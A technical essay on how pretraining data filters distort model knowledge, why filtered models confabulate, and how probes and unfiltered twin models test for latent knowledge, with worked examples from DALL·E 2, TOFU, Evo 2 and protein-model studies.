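A filter can also distort what a model learns about subjects that nobody meant to remove. The classic case is in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), which describes removing violent and sexual pictures from the training data of the company's image generator. To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, with and without it. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew men almost exclusively.

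OpenAI suggested that this may have happened because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and because the classifier may have been biased in what it flagged. After filtering, the word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent in captions and "man" 6 percent less, which supported the idea that the filter had disproportionately removed images of women.

The effect on the balance of the data follows from the share of each group that the filter keeps:

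odds after filtering = odds before × (share of women kept / share of men kept)

Going by the caption figures, the filter multiplied the ratio of women to men by 0.86/0.94, or 0.91. An even split would become 48 women to 52 men, far too small a change to explain a model that draws almost only men. Either the filter removed a much larger share of women from pictures of business life than from the data as a whole, or the model exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI published no count of the generated images that could help decide between these explanations.

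OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filter had removed disproportionately. If a filter keeps half the cats and a quarter of the dogs, counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI estimated the weights with a second classifier, which compared filtered with unfiltered data. Reweighting reduced the change in frequency for both words to about 1 percent, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The method cannot restore a group that the filter has removed completely.

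A year later, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) again pointed to sexualised imagery of women in image datasets and to biases that the filter may have learned.

The same arithmetic applies to text. Suppose that 90 of 100 documents about a compound discuss its toxicity, and a filter for chemical weapons removes 81 of those and none of the others. Only 9 of the remaining 19 documents discuss the danger, so the share falls from 90 to 47 percent. A model trained on the remaining documents could come to believe the compound is fairly harmless, even though none of them contains that claim.

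## Confabulation, and whether a gap can be noticed

A model may wrongly believe that a compound is fairly harmless because its training text, on balance, suggests this. But if someone asks how many milligrams of the compound would kill a rat, the model may give a number even though no remaining document contains that figure. This is confabulation, which means giving a specific, fluent answer without the information to support it. Researchers more often use the word "hallucination", which is broader and also covers mistakes such as misreading a document in the prompt.

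Suppose a model is trained without any text about Neptune. A user asks it when astronomers discovered the eighth planet, and it answers "1821". If the model had learned the correct date, 1846, and could have given it, the answer would be a lie. If the model had learned the wrong date from a faulty almanac in its training text, the answer would be a sincere false belief. The model would then use that date elsewhere, for example by reasoning that William Herschel, who died in 1822, could have heard the news. A calibrated guess would come with a confidence that matches its chance of being right, such as "probably in the nineteenth century, but I can't name the year". A confabulating model gives 1821 as fact, and may give 1863 if the user asks again.

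A confabulated answer can also be true. A model that picks a year at random will occasionally pick the correct one, 1846, but it has no more basis for that answer than for any other.

How much confabulation matters depends on the topic. An invented drug dose could injure the person who asked for it. If a model invents a procedure for growing a virus, the procedure will probably fail, which suits a developer who deliberately removed virology from the training data. However, a grader without laboratory experience might mistake the invented procedure for dangerous knowledge.

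### Why a gap does not teach a model to say "I don't know"

At each step a language model calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u)

The probabilities across the whole vocabulary always add up to 1, however little the model has learned about the subject. After "Astronomers discovered the eighth planet in", most of the probability goes to years, because the remaining training text contains thousands of sentences of this form about comets, moons and other planets. The model has learned from them that a year comes next, but not which year.

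The remaining text rarely teaches the model to say it doesn't know, either. People who don't know when something happened usually don't write about the date, so encyclopedias and newspapers contain far more answers than admissions of ignorance.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this observation into a mathematical bound. Take a mixture in which half the answers are correct and half are errors picked at random, and sort them by the model's own probabilities. An answer counts as correct if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. Then

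share of the model's own answers that are wrong ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here m is the share of the mixture that this procedure sorts wrongly, and V is the number of correct answers. δ measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model gives to the answers above the threshold with how often those answers occur in the text.

Suppose a filter has completely removed a person's birthday. One date is correct and 364 are wrong. A model with no reason to prefer any date gives each a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure labels every date an error. It therefore mislabels the correct half of the mixture, so m is one half, and δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which is consistent with a blind guess being wrong 364 times in 365.

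The bound is more informative about abstention. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but that reply is rare in the training text, so δ would be close to 1 and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. A model can therefore avoid these errors only by departing from the frequencies in its text, which pretraining pushes it to match. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to facts that are almost missing. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays.

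Post-training can change this if its scoring rewards abstention. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has some chance of being right. On EleutherAI's 868 four-option biology questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 217 by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know" every time.

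A penalty of k points for each wrong answer changes the calculation:

expected score of guessing = p − k(1 − p)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than k/(1 + k). Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), so that guessing is worthwhile only when p exceeds t. With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points, and a blind guess among four options loses 2 points on average. Nearly all the influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

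In an article published with the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 percent of the questions, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

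Filtering complicates post-training because the example answers come from people, or from other models, whose knowledge has no such gap. If the examples include confident statements about the removed topic, training on them rewards the filtered model for stating details it cannot support. A developer can train the model to refuse the whole subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, but that does not require the model to identify which facts it lacks.

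### Familiar names and missing facts

Models have internal signals related to what they know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about films, cities, songs and sports players. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then examined the models' activations with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens. Some latents were active on the names of known entities and others on the names of unknown ones, and the same latents did this for all four kinds of entity.

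These latents also influenced the model's answers. Artificially strengthening an "unknown" latent made the chat version of the model decline to answer questions about entities it knew, while strengthening a "known" latent made it answer questions about unfamiliar entities with invented details. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so pretraining had already produced the signal. Post-training had apparently connected it to refusal.

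Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of internal features that lead the model to decline to answer is active by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar-name features switch off the default and the model answers "basketball". When it is asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the default stays on and the model replies that it doesn't know. When Anthropic's researchers activated the familiar-name features by hand, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

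The same mechanism can fail without intervention. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The name was familiar enough to switch off the default, but the model apparently could not recall any of Karpathy's papers. When asked about a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not name a paper with confidence.

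If the signal depends mainly on names, the way a developer makes a gap should affect how the model responds to it. If a filter removes every mention of an obscure toxin, the toxin's name will be new to the model, which then has some chance of recognising this and declining to answer. A filter that removes laboratory methods for influenza leaves the word "influenza" in millions of news stories and health leaflets, so the name will be familiar even though the method is missing, as with Karpathy's papers. Models should therefore invent more answers after sentence filters and narrow topic filters than after the removal of every mention, at least if their refusals rely on this signal. This prediction is untested. Oji and colleagues' multiple-choice test could not settle it, because a model that answered wrongly was choosing a listed option, not inventing an answer.

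### What models say about text they never saw

The clearest examples come from TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. The authors are fictitious, so researchers can control exactly what a model has learned about them. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports on a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the benchmark without the 400 questions about 20 of the authors. This model never learned about those 20, although the gap was in its fine-tuning data, not its pretraining data.

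The researchers asked the model the 400 missing questions and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply contained specific information from the missing answer. GPT-4o classified 23.75 percent of the replies as containing it, compared with 98.25 percent for a model fine-tuned on all 200 authors. When the researchers rewrote the questions to omit the author's name, the figures fell to 3.6 and 15.6 percent.

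When asked about the gender identity of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the model replied that she is a member of the LGBTQ+ community, which matched the missing answer. When asked whether the romance writer Aysha Al-Hashim had tried other genres, it correctly replied that she had "occasionally dabbled in historical fiction", and it added that she drew on what she knew of her parents' professions. The researchers suggest that the model could give these answers because the missing profiles resemble those it had learned.

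These replies are correct but still fit the definition of confabulation, because the model had learned what answers about TOFU authors tend to contain and filled in the rest. An evaluator who counted correct answers as leftover knowledge would conclude that this model knew roughly a quarter of the material, when it had learned none of it. The judge did not sort the other 76 percent of replies into invented answers and admissions of ignorance, so the rate of confabulation could be anywhere from 24 percent to nearly 100 percent.

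A model that has unlearned the same material can behave very differently. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa to a version of Llama 2 7B that had first learned about all the authors. They had then applied unlearning, which removes knowledge from an already trained model, to exactly the material to be forgotten. The model replied that Hsiao Yun-Hwa "is a term used to identify the gender of a person" and then began repeating a sentence about how uncommon the name is. Kim and colleagues call this their gold-standard model because they gave the unlearning method the exact facts to remove, but they did not retrain it from scratch without those facts.

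The repetition is therefore poor evidence about ignorance. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a common unlearning method left a model repeating the word "always" in reply to everything, even questions about subjects it was supposed to keep. That model had lost the ability to write, whereas one that never learned about a subject can still write well, which makes its inventions hard to spot.

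*Position* (2026), a paper on what the term "machine unlearning" should mean, accepts this as a normal side effect of removing data. It argues that a model retrained without some documents may give plausible but wrong answers because it lacks the evidence, and that we should expect the same from a successfully unlearned model. On this view, an invented answer doesn't show that removal failed.

Very few studies measure confabulation in models pretrained on filtered data. EleutherAI and Anthropic mostly used multiple-choice tests, in which a model that knows nothing still has to pick an option. Luo and colleagues let their historical models answer freely about later events, but the recall scores count only correct answers, so an invented war and an "I don't know" both score zero. Rathi and Radford came closest by having a language model judge free answers to health questions, but a correctness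 score also doesn't separate invented answers from admissions of ignorance.

This would not be difficult to measure directly. Researchers could ask a filtered model and its unfiltered twin the same open questions, sort the replies into correct answers, abstentions and specific wrong answers, and compare how often each model gives a specific wrong answer. They would need to do this both before and after post-training, since a pretrained model has had no training in abstaining.

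### Models trained on placeholders

Replacing every name with a placeholder should weaken the familiarity signal, because "PERSON74" is no more familiar than "PERSON12". *Knowledgeless Language Models* compares models pretrained on such text with ordinary models of the same design, trained on the same amount of text. The models had between 135 million and about 3 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens.

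The method removed most factual recall. Without supporting text in the prompt, the placeholder models answered 0.4 to 3.9 percent of questions correctly on two tests, compared with 11.2 to 40.3 percent for the ordinary models. Some recall probably survived because the program that finds names missed about 13 percent of them. Replacing half of the names it found lowered average accuracy from 34.1 to 20.9 percent, and replacing three quarters lowered it to 9.0 percent.

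These scores include only correct answers, so they do not show whether the placeholder models make up fewer answers when they don't know. If both kinds of model answered every question, the placeholder models gave more false answers, and at least 96 percent of their answers were false. Both kinds may well have answered nearly every question, because the researchers fine-tuned each model on the training questions for each test, which teaches a model to reply in the expected form.

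The evidence is better for questions that come with supporting text. In one experiment, the models could search Wikipedia and had to answer from what they found or abstain.

| Test | Model | Score | Chose to search | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 38.2 | 41% | 21.5% |
| Natural Questions | Placeholder | 44.9 | 56% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary | 55.8 | 38% | 18.7% |
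| TriviaQA | Placeholder | 61.7 | 49% | 11.4% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | Ordinary | 80.6 | 34% | 14.9% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | Placeholder | 84.8 | 47% | 8.6% |

The placeholder models gave about 40 percent fewer unsupported answers on all three tests, partly because they searched more often. When the system supplied passages automatically, they also abstained more often, on 19 percent of Natural Questions items compared with 11 percent for the ordinary models.

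Having less to recall seems to make a model rely more on the text in its context. Random masking of tokens and shuffling of names during pretraining brought only small gains, so general disruption of the training text does not explain the result. But the comparison provides little evidence about a model with a gap in one topic, because such a model has memorised facts about everything else, receives real names in its prompts, and has had no particular practice in looking things up.

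### Whether a model can notice its own gap

A model can express doubt about an answer in several ways, any of which can warn that the information is missing. The simplest is the probability it gives to its own answer. *Knowledgeless Language Models* uses the probability of the first token as the model's confidence, and measures how well this separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. On questions that came with a passage, the ordinary model trained on 20 billion tokens reached 0.768 and the placeholder model 0.806.

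Even in the better model, a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one about a fifth of the time. A model set to abstain below some level of confidence would therefore still give many wrong answers or withhold many correct ones.

Training can improve this trade-off. The same researchers split a set of questions in two and trained each model on the first half. They then tested it on the second half, replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer", and trained it again on the result. This fits the abstentions to what each model itself gets wrong. Afterwards, 73.6 percent of the answers that the placeholder models attempted were right, compared with 52.7 percent for the ordinary models. By a rough calculation from these figures, wrong answers fell to about 8 percent of all questions for the placeholder models and 18 percent for the ordinary ones. However, both kinds of model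 declined to answer well over half of the questions.

Another method is to ask the same question several times. A model that has learned a date should repeat it, while one that is inventing a date has no reason to settle on a particular year. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the sampled answers by meaning and calculate

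H = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the probability in group c. If ten equally probable answers all give different years, H is 3.3 bits. If all ten give the same year, in whatever words, H is zero. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping by meaning.

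Kim and colleagues used agreement between a model's repeated answers to find out what it had learned about 20 TOFU authors. The model had been fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers about these authors. The researchers asked it to list everything it remembered about each one, without speculating or inventing anything. GPT-4o turned the lists into 757 short questions with answers, of which only 22.7 percent matched a fact in the training data. The researchers then asked the model each question five more times and used a separate program to estimate how strongly the new answers contradicted the original. They discarded questions whose average score reached a chosen limit.

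| Contradiction limit | Questions kept | Matching a training fact | Not matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 757 | about 172 | about 585 |
| 0.9 | 390 | about 149 | about 241 |
| 0.7 | 300 | about 129 | about 171 |
| 0.5 | 253 | about 117 | about 136 |

At the limit of 0.7 that Kim and colleagues chose, the check discarded about 71 percent of the answers that matched nothing in the training data and 25 percent of those that matched. More than half of the remaining answers were still unmatched. Some of these were consistent inventions that the check had missed, but others did come from the training data and failed only because the matching rule was strict. For example, the rule counted two short questions with the answers "Dhaka" and "Bangladesh" as unmatched because the original answer had combined both with the author's name.

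Sampling detects answers that vary, so if a model with gaps invents the same answer every time, that answer will pass as knowledge. The model that had never learned about Hsiao Yun-Hwa might repeat one reply because it best fits the pattern of the other profiles. A model trained on data without Neptune would answer "seven" every time someone asked how many planets there are.

A developer could also ask the model what it doesn't know, but models are poor sources of information about themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They named the right family but did not know their version, or whether they were the family's large or small model. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capability. The models barely changed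 their estimates when Variengien let them browse the web and run code to test themselves. Most of what change there was came from working out their cutoff date and inferring that they must be a model released after it.

This ignorance resembles the effect of a gap in the training data, because nobody can write about a model's abilities before the model exists. Variengien suggests that the models fill the gap with what their training text says about earlier systems. The results come from quick, preliminary work, but they give little reason to expect that a model could list the topics its developer had filtered out.

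### Finding a gap from outside

An outsider who cannot inspect the training data can look for topics on which a model knows less than it should. Dated events can reveal a gap in time, as in the tests of historical models. For a gap in a subject, it is hard to decide how much the model should know, since every model does worse on obscure facts than on famous ones.

One solution is to ask about facts that range from famous to obscure. The tester counts how often each fact appears in a large public collection of web text, which stands in for the developer's unfiltered data, and then asks about equally frequent facts in the suspected topic and in neighbouring ones. If accuracy falls with rarity in the same way across these topics, there is no sign of a gap. If the model knows obscure facts about plant diseases but not well-known ones about human viruses, something other than rarity is responsible.

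For example, suppose a model correctly answers 60 percent of questions about neighbouring topics of a given frequency, and the tester asks 40 questions about the suspected topic. Without a gap, the expected score is 24, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 3.1. A score of 10 would be 4.5 standard deviations below the expected score, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A score of 17 would be more ambiguous, because it is only 2.3 standard deviations below, and a tester who checked 1,000 topics would find about 11 that low by chance. Real topics also differ in difficulty by more than this calculation assumes, so a careful tester would require a larger deficit.

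No one seems to have published error rates for this kind of search. Researchers could measure them on models whose gaps are documented, such as EleutherAI's, by having testers look for the gap without knowing which model has it. Wide, shallow gaps, such as those left when OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, would probably be the hardest to find.

A gap in a model's knowledge also does not show what caused it, since a subject can be rare in the training data without anyone having removed it. In *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked three leading models, without access to search, how Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think current language models should be treated, and whether the two consider such models moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares are best known for arguing that advanced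 AI will probably kill everyone and that governments should halt its development.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered that Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider current models moral patients and see "zero moral obligation" to grant them rights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also said that Yudkowsky generally does not regard them as moral patients, but it was less confident about Soares and would not say that he categorically denies it. Claude Fable 5.2 answered that neither man claims to know and that, as far as it knew, both take the question seriously.

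Gemini's and Claude's answers cannot both be right, and Claude's fits the record better on Yudkowsky. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky wrote that current systems were probably only imitating talk of self-awareness, but that nobody knows for sure because people understand so little of what happens inside them.

Someone who had read only the two men's warnings might guess what Gemini said, since people who call a technology deadly seldom worry about its welfare. Their names appear often in writing about AI, but their remarks about the moral status of models make up a tiny part of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with other people's paper under the same conditions. Still, a single answer isn't enough to tell whether Gemini invented its claim or holds a false belief that it would defend and reason from. GPT-6 Astra's hedge about Soares is closer to a calibrated guess.

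Comparing the models with each other would not have exposed the error reliably. Two of the three gave similar accounts of Yudkowsky's view, perhaps because their developers train on much of the same web text and the models learn the same patterns from it. There is no sign that a developer removed the two men's remarks on purpose. A tester who found the same kind of mistake on a politically sensitive subject might suspect a filter, but would need the training data, or an otherwise identical model trained without the filter, to find out.

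## Latent knowledge and what can be recovered from a filtered model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can record the numbers it calculates while processing text, or train it further. Either method may reveal information that the model's ordinary answers do not show. That information is latent knowledge if it was already in the model's weights or internal states.

Suppose a researcher gets the correct year of Neptune's discovery, 1846, from the filtered model that answered 1821. If the researcher found it by fitting a probe to the model's activations or by rewording the question, the model already had the date, as long as the probe or the prompt did not supply it. But if the researcher trained the model on an astronomy textbook, the date came from the textbook, and a model that knew nothing about Neptune could learn it the same way.

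Researchers often call all of these results "recovery". A report of recovering dangerous knowledge from a filtered model may therefore mean that the filter failed, or only that the model can still learn.

### Elicitation without training

Elicitation means getting a model to show knowledge it already has. One method is to give it examples instead of a question. Given "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Kenya", a model may continue with "Nairobi". *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) found that such examples elicit significantly more facts than ordinary prompts. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give but do not contain the answer, so "Nairobi" must come from the weights. The biology abstracts that EleutherAI put in its prompts, by contrast, contained the answers.

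Another method is to ask repeatedly. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts Llama 3.1 8B as having latent knowledge of a biological term if at least one of 50 sampled answers gives the term's correct identifier in a standard catalogue. These identifiers have seven digits, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The same rule would not work for years. If each guess has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of n guesses is right is

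1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that guesses years at random from the correct century has about a 40 percent chance of giving the right year at least once in 50 answers.

Sampling can also miss knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge by how well it ranks possible answers:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

Suppose the candidates are 1846 and four wrong years, which makes four pairs. If the model gives two of the wrong years a higher probability than 1846, K is 0.5. A probe applied to the same model's activations gets a K of 1 if it scores 1846 above all four. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden when a score based on the model's internal states gives a clearly higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

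The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book. The probe's K was on average 40 percent higher than the best score from output probabilities, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent higher for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A random ranking would put the correct answer first about 1 percent of the time if there were 100 different wrong candidates.

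These were ordinary models, so the results do not show how much hidden knowledge to expect in a filtered one, but they do mean that a low score on ordinary questions is not enough to establish that a filter worked. Gekhman and colleagues also require that the probe be trained on different facts from those it is tested on, because otherwise the probe itself could supply the answers.

### How a linear probe works

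Each layer of a model produces a list of activations for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false, through the model and records the activations at one layer, often for the last token. The model's own weights stay fixed.

A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

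score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

For a yes-or-no label, the researcher converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

For example, if a model had only two activations, 1.2 and 0.4, and a probe had weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, the score would be 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5, which gives a 92 percent probability that the statement is true.

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and the constant that make its predictions as close as possible to the labels. When the label is a measurement, such as a temperature, the usual method is to use the score directly as the prediction and minimise the squared difference between score and label. The researcher then judges the probe only by its results on examples that were not used in the fitting, because a probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit a few dozen examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

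### Controls for what the probe itself has learned

A probe can do well even on new examples by using information it learned from its labels rather than from the model. Suppose a researcher gives the model trained without Neptune a series of dates from the 1870s and fits a probe to predict Neptune's orbital position on each date, using positions from a modern almanac as labels. Neptune moves about 2.2 degrees a year, so over a decade its position changes almost linearly with the date. If the model's activations contain the date in a simple form, the probe can predict the position for dates it was not fitted on. It learned the orbit from the almanac positions, and the model has still learned nothing about Neptune.

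One common control is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. If the new probe still does well, something is wrong with the test, for instance because the same examples appear in both halves of the data. Hewitt and Liang proposed a more demanding version in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They assigned each word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so that a probe could do well only by memorising which label belonged to which word. They then calculated

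selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95 percent accuracy on the real task and 90 percent on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, which suggests it may be memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, still presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probes.

Researchers disagree about how much selectivity reveals. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and that finding everything the activations contain may take a more complex probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from an untrained network, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe.

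Shuffling the labels would not reveal the problem in the Neptune example. Shuffling the positions would ruin the probe's predictions, so the original probe would appear to pass the test.

A different baseline is the probe's score on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Different inputs still produce different activations in such a network, and a probe can use those differences. Only the part of a probe's score above this baseline can be due to the model's training.

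The most useful control for a filtered model is its unfiltered twin. Suppose a probe's predictions correlate with the true values at 0.10 in an untrained network, 0.16 in the filtered model and 0.25 in the twin. Training on the remaining text then accounts for 0.06 of the correlation, and the removed text for another 0.09. If the twin also scored 0.16, the removed text would have added nothing the probe could use. That could mean the filter missed most of the relevant text, but more likely the probe relies on something the model can learn equally well from the remaining text, as with the dates in the Neptune example.

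A researcher can also fit the probe on a subject that the filter did not remove and test it on the one that it did. If a probe fitted only on the positions of other planets could locate Neptune, the answer could not have come from the labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses no labels. It searches the activations for a pattern that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Across six models, this method was on average 4 percent more accurate at answering questions than asking the models directly.

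### Evo 2 and its missing viruses

In October 2025, Boyi Wei, Zora Che and colleagues used probes to look for latent knowledge in Evo 2, an open model that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. Its developers had removed viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* describes the tests, called BioRiskEval.

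In one test, researchers compared Evo 2's ranking of the effects of mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Ranking the mutations by the probability Evo 2 gave each sequence produced a correlation of only 0.034, while a linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.159. In a second test, a probe predicted the virulence of different strains of one virus with a correlation of 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

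Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 has probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter. Scale AI, where several of them worked, says the finding demonstrates that such knowledge "may persist in the model's hidden layers".

Their own control supports a weaker conclusion. They fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, which they describe as not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlations were 53 percent higher for mutations and 77 percent higher for virulence, so Llama's must have been about 0.10 and 0.26, or roughly two thirds and just over half of Evo 2's. Much of the probes' performance therefore did not require a model trained on DNA, let alone one that had learned about viruses.

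The rest of Evo 2's score could come from general features of DNA. A model can learn from bacteria, plants and animals which changes tend to disrupt a gene, and some of that knowledge also applies to viruses. The researchers had no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so they could not measure how much the missing viruses would have added. They also did not report results for an untrained network or shuffled labels.

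A probe fitted to Evo 2 did about as well on mutations as ESM-2, a protein model trained without a virus filter. But the comparison favoured Evo 2, because its probe was fitted using 5,600 labelled mutations from the same laboratory experiments that supplied the test questions. ESM-2's rankings came from its own probabilities, without a probe or labelled mutations.

The virulence probe was fitted on far fewer examples, only 37, and tested on 332. With so few labels, much of the information it used must already have been in the activations. But strains of the same virus are related, so the probe may simply have predicted similar virulence for strains with similar sequences.

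When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on viral data, its probability-based ranking of mutations improved from 0.034 to 0.164, but the probe scores hardly changed. They interpret this as evidence that the knowledge was already in the activations. The result is at least as consistent with the probe relying on general features, since a probe that relied on knowledge of viruses should have improved once the model learned more about them. Evo 2's results therefore look more like transfer from other organisms than a failure to remove viral data, although only a comparison with a twin could show which explanation is right.

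Someone with laboratory measurements could use such features wherever they came from. The practical risk depends on how good the predictions are. Wei and colleagues describe the correlation for mutations as modest and the model's present abilities as "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

### Protein models with unfiltered twins

A year later, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, ran the missing comparison on protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein model learns to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. The researchers trained models from scratch with the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data with viral proteins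 removed.

The table compares models trained without labelled viral proteins, which made up 0.88 percent of the data, with otherwise identical models trained on the unfiltered data. The first column of results shows the average fall in the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid, calculated from the reported losses.

| Parameters | Probability of correct amino acid | Correlation for effects of mutations | Precision of contact probe |
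|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | −0.6% | +0.001 | – |
| 35 million | −1.9% | −0.002 | – |
| 150 million | −7.1% | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | −11.8% | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | −15.9% | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

The filter had a larger effect on larger models. On mutations, only the changes at the two largest sizes were statistically significant. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. At every size, the average probability the filtered model gave to the correct amino acid stayed within 1 percent of its twin's.

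The effect grew because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered ones. The filtered models therefore improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones without any labelled viral proteins, though the true figure could plausibly be between 13 and 60 percent. For mutations in other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. As filtered models get larger, they can apply more of what they learn from other data to viruses, but the amount they miss by not training on viral data grows even more.

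Filtering also affected the viruses unevenly. In the largest model, one family accounted for more than three quarters of the increase in loss. The unfiltered models predicted this family's proteins best, so filtering could worsen those predictions more than ones that were already poor.

Maiwald and colleagues also used a probe, but their design avoids the main problem with the Evo 2 probe. Their probe predicts which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. They fitted it on 20 non-viral proteins and tested it on 1,403 viral ones, so it could not have learned anything specific to viruses from the labels. The filtered model's precision was at most 2.8 percentage points below the twin's. This is direct evidence that a probe can read useful information about viral proteins from a model whose data contained almost none of them, because viral and non-viral proteins largely follow the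 same folding rules.

### Separating elicitation from general improvement

In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether training on permitted data could bring out knowledge the filter had failed to remove. They took a 3-billion-parameter model whose stricter filter had also removed close relatives of viral proteins, and trained it to predict laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the measurements for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the original gap between the filtered model and its twin.

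It would be easy to conclude that 63 percent of the missing ability was hidden in the model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered twin:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.141 | 0.214 | 0.073 |
| Unfiltered twin | 0.257 | 0.305 | 0.048 |
| Gap | 0.116 | 0.091 | – |

The twin gained about two thirds as much as the filtered model, so that share of the filtered model's gain probably reflects a general improvement at predicting the effects of mutations. The gap between the two models narrowed by only 0.025, or 22 percent. Even that extra gain need not reflect latent knowledge, because a model that starts further behind may have more to gain from the same training.

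Researchers should generally give the unfiltered twin the same treatment as the filtered model. If the filtered model improves after training on data that contains nothing about the removed topic, and its twin does not, latent knowledge is a good explanation. EleutherAI's filtered text models did not improve after such training.

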